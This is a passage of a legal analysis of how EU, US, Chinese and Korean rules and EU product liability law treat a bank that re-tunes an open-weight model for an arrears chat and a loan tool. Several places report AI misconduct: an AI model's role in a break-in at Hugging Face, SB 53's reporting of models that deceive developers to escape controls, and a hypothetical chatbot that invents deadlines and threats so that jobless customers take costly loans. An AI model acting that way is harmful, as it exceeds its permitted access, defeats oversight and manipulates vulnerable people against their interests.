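Other cases are harder to judge, such as a model that might start out in a back office and gradually become essential to a service for customers without anyone deciding that it should. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies, discusses such cases in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). Andrš also warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026).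 Her example is an unreleased OpenAI research model that had the broadest confirmed role in a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

For AI systems, the Act covers in-house use more clearly. It applies to systems that a company puts into service, which includes supplying a system for its own use in the EU. The bank is the provider of both its chat and its loan tool because it builds them around the downloaded model and runs them under its own name. It is also their deployer because it uses them. This holds however little computing the bank uses.

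### How Article 25 fits a developer that released only a model

Article 25 deals with cases in which responsibility for a system passes from one company to another. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the text as amended in July 2026 by the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to the Act. A company takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

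- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service, although a contract may allocate the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The first provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it has to cooperate with the new one. The Omnibus specified that this includes providing sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The first provider does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

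Suppose the bank had bought a finished collections chatbot from a software company and then started using it to assess loan applications. The change of purpose would make the bank the provider of a high-risk system. The software company would have to help the bank unless it had ruled out such changes. For example, if the company knew that the chatbot tended to treat anyone who had ever missed a payment as dishonest, it would have to tell the bank.

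The bank's case differs because the original developer published only a model. The bank built the first system and was its provider from the outset. The duty to cooperate falls on "the provider that initially placed the AI system on the market", and no such company exists here. A lawyer might argue that weights published with ready-to-run software already amount to a system. Even if that argument succeeded for some releases, a developer could probably avoid the duty by adding a sentence that rules out high-risk uses.

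Article 25(4) covers third parties that supply something used in a high-risk AI system, and the amended text expressly includes AI models. The supplier and the system's provider must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt, unless they are supplying general-purpose AI models.

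The bank would need an agreement with the developer of the language model in its loan tool, but not with the developer of an open-source program that the tool used to read application forms. The article does not explain the difference. The likely reason is that a general-purpose model determines much of what a system does, so the system's provider would struggle to show compliance without knowing a good deal about the model.

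The Act's two open-source rules are in tension. Article 53 excuses the developer of an openly released model from preparing documentation for companies that build on it. Article 25(4) requires the same developer to agree in writing on the information it will give to each company that uses the model in a high-risk system. The developer of a popular model does not know who most of these companies are. The Apache 2.0 license is written, but it does not commit the developer to providing information or assistance, so it seems unlikely to count as the required agreement.

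CERRE also points out that paragraph 4 has no opt-out like the one in paragraph 2, so a developer that forbids high-risk uses may still have to assist a company that ignores the ban. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that a high-risk provider may be unable to identify all its suppliers, let alone make contracts with them. It suggests passing information through existing contracts, supported by public disclosure and, for the most sensitive material, disclosure to regulators.

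With an open-weight model, the only existing contract is usually the licence, so the bank would have to rely mostly on what the developer discloses publicly. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may also publish voluntary template terms for contracts between suppliers and providers of high-risk systems. A developer could attach these terms to its downloads but is not obliged to. If the developer refuses any agreement, the bank would have to choose another model, or go ahead and hope that the authorities accept the developer's public documentation.

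### Whether new human feedback is a substantial modification

The Act defines a substantial modification as a change to a system, after it has reached the market or gone into service, that the provider did not foresee in the initial conformity assessment. This assessment checks whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

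The bank's first round of re-tuning is therefore not a substantial modification, however much it changes the model's values. The downloaded model was never a high-risk system, so it has no earlier assessment to compare the result with. CERRE makes the same point about general-purpose AI systems. There could be a substantial modification only if the bank re-tunes its loan system after assessing it.

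CERRE comes close to addressing this situation when it recommends that the Commission publish a list of changes that may alter a system's risks and so affect compliance. Among changes to the model, it includes "post-training on new human feedback" and fine-tuning on different data. The list would not settle any particular case, because CERRE would also consider how much the system's performance changes, or qualities such as bias and robustness. Re-tuning the bank's loan tool on new comparisons from lending staff would probably count as substantial if the tool then treated some groups of applicants noticeably worse, but probably not if its explanations only became shorter.

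The strength of tuning ought to matter as well. The bank could keep its old comparisons and lower beta from 1 to 0.1, which might change the loan tool's behaviour more than new comparisons would. CERRE does not discuss beta, but it describes a retailer that adjusts the scoring weights in its hiring software. That adjustment may shift the risks even though the retailer changes neither the code nor the training data. The same reasoning applies to beta, which the bank sets in a configuration file.

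The bank can avoid some of this uncertainty in its first assessment. If that assessment provides for re-tuning every quarter and sets limits on the effects, later rounds within those limits are not substantial modifications. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. But Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can predict how far fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt one will arrive soon. The bank would be safer defining its limits by results, such as the largest acceptable shift in recommendations for any group of applicants, and running the same tests after every round.

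A long series of small changes could still add up to a very different model. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reviews of their combined effect, though it also wants routine updates to generally stay outside the regime. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that gave support or input to the paper's series, and all three would benefit from a lenient rule. The concern about routine updates is still reasonable, because providers would make fewer corrections if each one required a new assessment.

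Official guidance on this division of duties is incomplete. When CERRE published its paper in June 2026, the AI Office was still working on guidelines about substantial modification and responsibilities along the value chain, and it does not appear to have published final versions since. The Commission has released draft guidelines on the related question of which systems count as high-risk, and opened a consultation on them on 19 May 2026, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

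CERRE also finds no rule that directly requires a company to tell the original provider when it modifies a system. The bank could re-tune its loan tool every quarter for years without the base model's developer ever knowing.

### The bank's two uses

The table shows the position in December 2026, assuming that the bank's base model has an Apache 2.0 licence and no systemic risk.

| Party and role | Main duties | Status |
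|---|---|---|
| Original developer, as provider of the model | Copyright policy and public training summary | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
| Original developer, as supplier to the loan system | Written agreement on information and assistance | Adopted; applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Bank, as modifier of the model | None below the compute threshold | Guidelines in use but not binding |
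| Bank, as provider of the arrears chat | Tell customers that they are dealing with AI; mark generated text | In force |
| Bank, as provider and deployer of the loan system | The full set of high-risk duties | Adopted; apply from 2 December 2027 |

**(a) Answering customers in arrears.** The Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention debt collection. But the chat might count as high-risk if it assessed customers' finances to decide who could have a repayment plan, because that begins to resemble a credit assessment. If it only answers messages, the bank's duties are mainly about transparency. The bank must make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system and mark the generated text in a form that software can detect. A reply can meet both duties without mentioning relief. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Omnibus, notes that systems on the market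 before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule.

The Act's prohibitions could matter more. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability, including her economic situation, if they materially distort her behaviour in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban also applies to companies that only use a system, regardless of compute or whether the system is on the high-risk list. A system that invents a deadline and so frightens an unemployed customer into borrowing at a high rate might well fall under the ban. The ordinary pay-now reply is a weaker case, since it is polite and may be true. The bank still could not rely only on its good intentions, because the ban covers a system's effects as well as its objectives.

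**(b) Helping to assess loan applications.** The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example of a high-risk use. The Act exempts some systems that perform preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people, and assessing someone's creditworthiness almost always involves profiling. The bank is therefore unlikely to qualify for the exemption, even if its model only does preparatory work for a loan officer.

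As the provider of the loan system, the bank will have to manage its risks, document it, arrange for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and robustness. It will also have to complete a conformity assessment and register the system in an EU database. The requirement that bears most directly on values is that training data must be relevant to the system's purpose and sufficiently representative of the people it will affect. The bank would find it very hard to defend its comparisons, because none of them concern loan applicants.

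The reward model's scores determined how the loan system's own weights changed, so the bank would have a poor argument if it replied that the comparisons trained only the reward model, which is not part of the loan system. With DPO, which has no separate reward model, the bank could not make this argument at all. The Omnibus also widened the legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. The bank could rely on this wider basis to check whether the collections data had made the model unfair to certain applicants, but the change does not require anyone to do so.

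The bank has further duties as a deployer. Article 26 requires it to follow the system's instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs. The bank must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide their case. Some of these duties provide less protection when the provider and the deployer are the same company, because the bank writes the instructions it must follow and reports problems first to itself.

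Lenders must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission has asked for comments on a draft questionnaire for this purpose (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The assessment could reveal the mismatch between collections data and loan applicants early, if the people who complete it know where the comparisons came from.

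The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, including credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The later date would apply to a hospital that re-tuned a model for use in a medical device. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole supervision of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The bank uses someone else's model, so national authorities will supervise its loan system, though their powers to see its data are a separate question.

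Under the postponement, Orrick explains, a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 becomes subject to the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private bank has no such deadline. Assuming the rule treats in-house systems the same way, the bank could start using its loan tool in November 2027 and avoid most of the high-risk duties for as long as it left the tool alone. Awkwardly, if it later collected proper lending comparisons and re-tuned the model to treat applicants more fairly, the improvement could count as a substantial modification and trigger all of those duties.

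## How rules in the United States and Asia treat the modifier

If the bank had branches in Denver, Shanghai and Seoul, the same re-tuned model would fall under rules that have little in common with the EU's. The regimes differ on what makes a modifier responsible, whether use inside the company counts, and whether any duty concerns the model's values.

### Training compute in California and New York

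California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). It covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 16 times the compute used to train the bank's base model. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that total includes compute for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning ..." that the developer applies to an earlier model.

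It is unclear whose compute counts when a company fine-tunes a model that someone else trained. The better reading seems to be that the modifier has to use 10²⁶ operations itself to become a frontier developer, because the Act defines the term by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". This reading also fits the legislature's stated wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. If the modifier instead inherited the original total, an afternoon's tuning of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would make it a frontier developer.

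The bank is outside the Act either way, because its base model and its tuning together stay far below the threshold. The answer would matter to a bank that re-tuned a much larger model. The strictest duties fall on frontier developers whose corporate group took in more than $500 million in the previous year, whether or not the money came from AI. If the modifier inherited the original model's total, an ordinary regional bank could fall into the top tier and have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks in a model whose original training it knows little about.

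California may clarify this soon. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update these definitions, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. It must consider how easily people can tell in advance whether the Act covers them.

A developer that keeps a frontier model in-house has less to publish. It must publish a transparency report when it makes a new or substantially modified model available to a third party, and customers using a chat service would probably count as third parties. Large frontier developers must still assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

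SB 53 barely regulates a model's values. It focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, such as an attack with a weapon that the model helped to build. Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Act does not cover a model that misleads a customer about her options.

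New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* notes that the Act's compute threshold is the same as California's and also includes later fine-tuning, so there is the same doubt about whose compute counts. The Act covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

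New York's Department of Financial Services could settle the question. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's broad powers to make and enforce rules under the Act. The department also supervises banks, so it is likely to hear from any considering re-tuning a frontier model.

### A change of use in Colorado

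Colorado regulates the decisions that a system influences, regardless of how much compute went into the system. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the governor signed a law on 14 May 2026 that repealed and replaced the state's 2024 AI Act. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated technology that materially influences consequential decisions about people, including lending decisions. A score or recommendation can be enough, so the law would cover a loan tool like the bank's even if a loan officer made the final decision.

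A company becomes a developer if it intentionally and substantially modifies a technology in a way that brings it under the law. The law defines such a modification as a deliberate change that materially alters the system's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. Turning a general chat model into a loan assessor fits this definition, but lowering beta from 1 to 0.1 in a tool that already assesses loans does not, even if the tool then recommends refusing far more applicants.

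The 2024 Act defined the same term by the effect of a change, which had to create a new and reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. New comparisons or a lower beta could have met that definition. Colorado has therefore given up a test that might have covered some changes in a model's values.

The new law has a separate rule for changes in behaviour. A developer must notify deployers of a "material update", which includes a change to model parameters or default settings that is likely to materially affect relevant outputs. This helps a lender that buys its software, but a bank that re-tunes its own tool has nobody to notify.

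Such a bank may not even count as a developer. The law excludes anyone who develops and uses a technology for internal purposes without making it available to another person for use in a consequential decision. A bank that decides the loan applications it receives seems to fit this exclusion, although an applicant could argue that lending to the public is not an internal purpose.

The original developer is probably not a developer under the law either. A general-purpose model is not in itself a lending tool. The law also excludes a company whose product an unaffiliated party modifies for a different use, and a supplier that does not actually know its component is part of a covered system. The bank's loan tool could therefore have a deployer but no developer.

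That matters because a developer has to tell deployers what categories of data it trained the system on, what the system's limitations are and which uses are inappropriate. A refused applicant can ask the bank for the tool's name, version and developer and for the sources of the personal data, but the bank only has to share what it received from the developer. Read literally, this excuses the bank from answering about the comparisons, because it learned about them first-hand instead of from a supplier. The attorney general might close this gap when writing the disclosure rules, which Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) notes must be ready before the law takes effect.

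Slater (2026) argues in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that duties should match what each party knows and controls, which is the general principle behind Colorado's exclusion of original developers. One example is California's age-signal law, which legislators revised so that a distributor of an operating system is not responsible if its licence lets people copy, modify and redistribute the software. Under this principle, the original developer should not have to police the bank's loans. But the principle does not support excluding the bank as well, because the bank knows more about the tuning, and has more control over it, than anyone else.

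The bank would still have a deployer's duties. It must tell applicants beforehand that it uses such a tool. If it refuses a loan or offers materially worse terms, it has 30 days to explain the tool's part in the decision. The applicant can have inaccurate personal data corrected and, where commercially reasonable, have the decision reviewed by a trained person with authority to override it who does not simply defer to the tool. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 companies will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement.

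Colorado's law would mostly not cover the arrears chat. It exempts software that answers questions in ordinary language if nobody intends it for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids using its output for them. The Apache 2.0 licence contains no such policy, so the bank would need to write one. The chat would lose the exemption if it started deciding who could have a payment pause. But failing to tell a customer that a pause exists is hard to classify as a decision about her.

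None of these provisions specifies what the bank's model should favour. Existing discrimination law still applies, and complying with the new law is no defence to a discrimination claim. The privacy group EPIC complained that the rewrite removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

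### Federal attempts to override state law

No federal statute had displaced these state laws by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast describes a year of attempts to displace them through an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 Act, but the state replaced it before any court ruled.

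The leading bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would preserve state rules for deployers and users, and so probably most of what Colorado requires of a bank. In November a co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed preserving state laws that are more protective than the bill. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws.

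The House bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), measures developers partly by their spending, including money spent on fine-tuning and modification. A modifier could therefore reach its thresholds, though few would in practice. The tier for large developers starts at $1 billion of such spending, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), while Thomson Reuters's whole two-year project cost about $40 million.

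The proposed agency statement is closer to the bank's case. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, asked for comments on what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) says the statement targets companies that steer a system towards undisclosed objectives instead of those that users request or reasonably expect. A company could avoid a charge of deception by disclosing repeatedly and conspicuously that its system puts other objectives first, according to Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026).

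The FTC was mainly concerned with political ideology, but its theory fits debt collection rather well. A customer who has lost her job may reasonably expect an answer that covers her options. If the lender never told her that collections staff had shaped the replies, she could argue that the lender had steered her. Her claim would be against the lender, because the original developer told her nothing. A one-sentence notice at the top of the chat that the assistant gives priority to repayment might be enough to remedy the problem.

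The proposal would not reach the bank, because the FTC Act leaves banks to other regulators, but it could reach a non-bank lender or a collection agency. It was still a proposal in late November. The FTC also used it to argue that federal law overrides some state AI laws, and named Colorado's as one that "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models" (FTC, 2026). That argument hardly applies to the replacement law, which mostly requires notices and explanations. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law in any case.

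### Neutrality rules for federal purchases

US procurement rules address model values directly. Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion.

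The Office of Management and Budget sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. Its December 2025 guidance requires vendors to provide at least an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, help for users and a way to report problems. An agency that wants more detail can ask about training after the initial stage and about changes a vendor has made to a model it did not develop.

These rules bind agencies directly and vendors through their contracts. Suppose a company re-tunes an open-weight model and sells it to a federal agency to answer people who have fallen behind on government loans. The company must ensure that the model meets the contract's terms, even if its leanings came from the base model. If the company still doesn't comply after a chance to fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge it the cost of taking the model out of service. The original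 developer has no contract with the agency and owes it nothing.

The duty is weakest when an agency downloads the model and re-tunes it with its own staff, even though the government then has the most control over the model's values. There is no vendor to bind, and the order left agency heads to decide, with guidance on what to consider, whether to apply the principles to models that agencies develop themselves.

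The word "intentionally" also limits the neutrality principle. A vendor that unknowingly passed on a leaning inherited from the base model would have a reasonable defence. A preference for prompt repayment is not partisan or ideological in the usual sense, so collections staff could teach it to a government model without breaching the principle. An invented deadline would be harder to reconcile with the truth-seeking principle. An answer that left out the right to a payment pause might also breach that principle, at least if the borrower had asked about her options.

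### Services to the public in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The service provider is responsible, whether it trained its own model, re-tuned someone else's or uses one over the internet.

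If a Chinese bank carried out the same project, the measures would probably cover its arrears chat, because its customers are members of the public, but probably not its loan tool if only loan officers saw the output. This is nearly the reverse of the bank's position in Colorado and the EU. China's Personal Information Protection Law would still require automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and would give applicants a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them.

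A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. A collections chat does not obviously fall into this category, but many ordinary chatbots have gone through the process. The Cyberspace Administration of China allows a simpler registration for services that directly call a model already on file. A bank that has re-tuned the weights no longer offers the model the original developer filed, so it would more likely need the full procedure.

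The measures explicitly require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to take steps to prevent discrimination when they choose training data and when they build and optimise models. Providers must also set clear, specific and workable rules for labelling training data, train the labellers and check samples of their work. Comparing replies is plausibly a form of labelling, in which case a page of judging instructions that left out relief might not be specific enough.

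TC260, China's standards committee for cybersecurity, turned parts of this into tests in a 2024 technical document. A model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 percent of a set it ought to answer. These tests would have detected both kinds of damage that Han and Takahashi measured in re-tuned models. Under the same document, providers should have different people label data and review the labels, and should use only models already on file when they build on another company's. A national standard that covers much of the same material took effect in November 2025.

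TC260's advice on open models is more general. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that TC260 recommends that developers and open-source communities work more closely on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying security obligations. Tse's team comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open models.

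China's rules come closer to regulating preference data than any American rule does, but they serve the state's priorities as well as the customer's. A filing officer who checked the bank's chatbot for forbidden political content could approve it without noticing that it never mentions a payment pause.

### Developers and users of AI in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, distinguishes businesses that develop and supply AI from businesses that use that AI to provide their own products or services. It has no separate category for a modifier. The bank would probably belong to the second group while it served only its own customers, and to the first if it supplied the re-tuned model to other lenders.

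Most of the Act's duties apply to both groups, which makes the distinction less important. For the arrears chat, the bank would have to tell customers in advance that the service uses generative AI and label the output. The Act lists loan screening among its "high-impact" uses, which require risk management, human oversight, user protection and records of these measures. As far as technically possible, the business must also be able to explain the main criteria behind a result and give an overview of the training data. A fair overview of the bank's data would have to mention that the comparisons came from collections.

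Under the Act's enforcement decree, a business can apparently rely on the developer's compliance if it does not materially change the system's functions. Re-tuning seems to matter mainly because it removes this option. The bank would lose little, though, because the developer of a general open-weight model is unlikely to have carried out the measures for loan screening.

Whether purely internal use counts is less certain. A company whose employees use AI to draft memos is an ordinary user without these duties. Employees also use a loan tool internally, but it helps provide a service to applicants. The Act's reference to loan screening would achieve little if every lender could call itself an ordinary user. Extra safety duties apply only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, far more than the bank's model used. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year from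 the start date, so in December 2026 enforcement still relies mostly on guidance and correction.

Singapore has only voluntary guidance on this question. Its 2024 framework for generative AI suggests dividing responsibility by how much control each party has, and recognises that deployers have more control over open-weight models. It also advises deployers to download models from reputable platforms, which protects against tampered files but not against a deployer's own choices.

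### The bank's project in each jurisdiction

The table assumes that the bank or a local equivalent re-tunes the same 70-billion-parameter model and uses it only for its own customers.

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Arrears chat | Loan tool | Duties about values |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: in force | Outside; too little compute | Outside; too little compute | Catastrophic risks only |
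| New York RAISE Act: applies from 1 January 2027 | Outside; too little compute | Outside; too little compute | No rule on weighing lender against borrower |
| Colorado SB 26-189: applies from 1 January 2027 | Exempt if a use policy rules out consequential decisions | Bank is the deployer; there may be no developer | None new; discrimination law still applies |
| FTC statement on steering: proposal | A non-bank lender might have to disclose that repayment comes first | Little bearing | No undisclosed objectives |
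| US procurement: order of July 2025, guidance of December 2025 | Outside unless sold to a federal agency | Outside unless sold to a federal agency | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality |
| China's generative AI measures: in effect since August 2023 | Covered; full filing possible | Probably outside if only staff see the output | Official values, discrimination, rules for labelling |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act: in effect since January 2026, no fines yet | Notice and labels | Probably high-impact, with oversight and explanation | No set priorities |

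## Who pays when a re-tuned model causes harm

Regulators can enforce most of the duties described so far by ordering changes or imposing fines, but fines go to the state. To get her money back, the customer who lost her job and borrowed at a high rate needs a claim of her own. She has to establish four things, and private re-tuning makes each harder to prove: that she suffered a kind of harm the law compensates, that the model was defective or someone was at fault, that the defect or fault caused her harm, and that the party she is suing is liable for it.

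### What a claimant has to prove

The harm is easy to miss. She borrowed because she thought she had to pay by Friday, and unless someone tells her she could have asked for a pause, she won't know she lost anything.

A defect is also hard to see from one conversation, where an offer to accept a smaller payment looks like ordinary customer service. The defect becomes clear from how rarely the model mentions relief across thousands of conversations, and only the bank has those logs.

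To prove causation, she has to compare what happened with what would otherwise have happened. In the idealised figures used earlier, the base model leaves out relief in 20 percent of replies, and the model tuned at a beta of 1 leaves it out in 43 percent. If tuning only adds omissions to those the base model would have made anyway, the chance that it caused a particular omission is

chance = (omission rate after tuning − omission rate before) / omission rate after tuning

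This gives 53 percent at a beta of 1, 71 percent at 0.5 and 80 percent at 0.1. Common-law courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, so a claimant would barely succeed at a beta of 1. German courts normally require the judge to be convinced, so even 80 percent might not be enough.

If the bank had a legal duty to mention relief, the court should compare its model with one that always does so. That would help her, because it would no longer matter how often the base model omits relief. She would still have to show that she would have asked for a pause and received one. She could not compare the bank's model with the base model without the omission rates, which are on the bank's machines.

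She at least knows she was dealing with the bank, but she is unlikely to know who made the base model unless its licence requires the bank to display the name.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

Product liability removes one of these burdens, because the claimant does not have to prove fault. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December. In the first week of December 2026, the rules are therefore adopted but do not yet apply.

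The 1985 law still governs older products, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software. If the bank launched its arrears chat in November 2026, the chat would start under the old law. A later round of re-tuning could bring it under the new Directive, which treats a substantially modified product as newly put into service at the time of the modification.

Each member state must also write the Directive into national law by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany has since passed its law and promulgated it on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Austria still had no government bill on 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, a customer could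 not sue a private bank on the Directive alone, although judges would have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

The bank can count as a manufacturer even if it never sold the model to anyone, because the Directive's definition includes a company that develops a product for its own use. The Directive's term "putting into service" also covers the first commercial use of a product that nobody has placed on the market. Banking is a service, which the Directive does not cover as such, but the claim would be against the bank as the maker of its software.

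The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach under the old law in *Veedfald* (2001). A Danish hospital service had made a fluid for flushing donor kidneys and used it in its own hospitals. When a defective batch ruined a kidney, the court held that the product was in circulation even though it had never left the hospital service's control. In-house use is therefore a weak defence for the bank. But someone who only uses a finished product does not become its manufacturer. Januschewsky, who makes software himself, gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT.

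The bank's better argument is that the harm came from information, which the Directive excludes from its definition of a product. Wagner (2026), a law professor in Berlin, applies this exclusion to chatbots in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an opinion for the German parliament. He relies on the *Krone* case, in which the Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. In his view, product liability does not cover grossly wrong medical advice from a chatbot, even if it injures someone.

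The opposing argument is that a chatbot, unlike a newspaper column, which is fixed content, produces its reply by running software, and the Directive names AI systems as software that can cause damage through its execution. Wagner's reading seems sound for a model that only gives advice, but less so for one that controls equipment or blocks a payment. No court has yet settled this question under the new law.

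### Which company counts as the manufacturer

The bank is the manufacturer of its arrears chat because it developed the chat, and it is liable for any defective component it built in. The Directive also treats a company as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Where product safety rules set no test of their own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

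- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

Neither condition depends on computing power, so a company that re-tunes a finished chatbot could become its manufacturer while using far less than the AI Act's one-third threshold. Lowering beta might be enough to make the company a manufacturer. If the original developer anticipated fine-tuning in its risk assessment, the first condition would be harder to meet.

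A modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part the modification did not affect. This works for a machine with new brakes and an old engine, but full tuning changes weights throughout a model. Even if the company trains only a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone, both sets of weights produce the replies. The bank could not use this defence for its own chat in any case, since it is responsible for the whole system.

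The original developer could be liable as the maker of a component. It would avoid liability if it proved that the design of the bank's system caused the defect, which would be its obvious defence to a complaint about the pay-now reply. It may also be exempt altogether, because the Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

Many open-weight developers may not qualify for that exemption. The Directive describes open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared, and these developers usually keep their training code private. Free supply can also be commercial. Putting software on an open repository is not commercial by itself, but a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its cloud service arguably acts in the course of business. Januschewsky suspects that when a company offers a free tool on its website,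 the business context matters more than the lack of a price. He says he is not sure, but the Directive's wording supports his view.

A non-profit laboratory is therefore more likely to be exempt than Google or Alibaba, even if all three use Apache 2.0. If the developer is exempt, the bank alone is liable for defects in the base model. If the developer is liable but based outside the EU, the customer can claim against the developer's importer or authorised representative, but the AI Act excuses many open-source developers from appointing a representative. In practice, the bank may be the only party the customer can sue.

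### Why the bank's customer probably has no claim

The Directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally. Purely economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim under the Directive on their own. The customer who lost her job paid extra interest, which is a purely economic loss, so her claim would probably fail even if the bank handed over every comparison and admitted that its model was badly trained. A claim by an applicant who was wrongly refused a loan would fail for the same reason.

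Her position would change if the invented deadline and the threat of legal action at midnight gave her an anxiety disorder, because personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. If she overcame the argument about information, she could claim for treatment, lost earnings and, where national law allows it, suffering. The extra interest would probably remain outside the claim because it resulted from the reply, not her illness.

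### Disclosure and presumptions

Suppose she sues the bank and submits a medical certificate and a screenshot of the threat. If this evidence makes her claim plausible, the court can order the bank to disclose relevant evidence of its own, which might include the judging instructions, the scores the reward model gave to invented deadlines, and the value of beta. The court can also require the bank to compile its records into a document she can understand, since she would learn very little from 100,000 raw comparisons.

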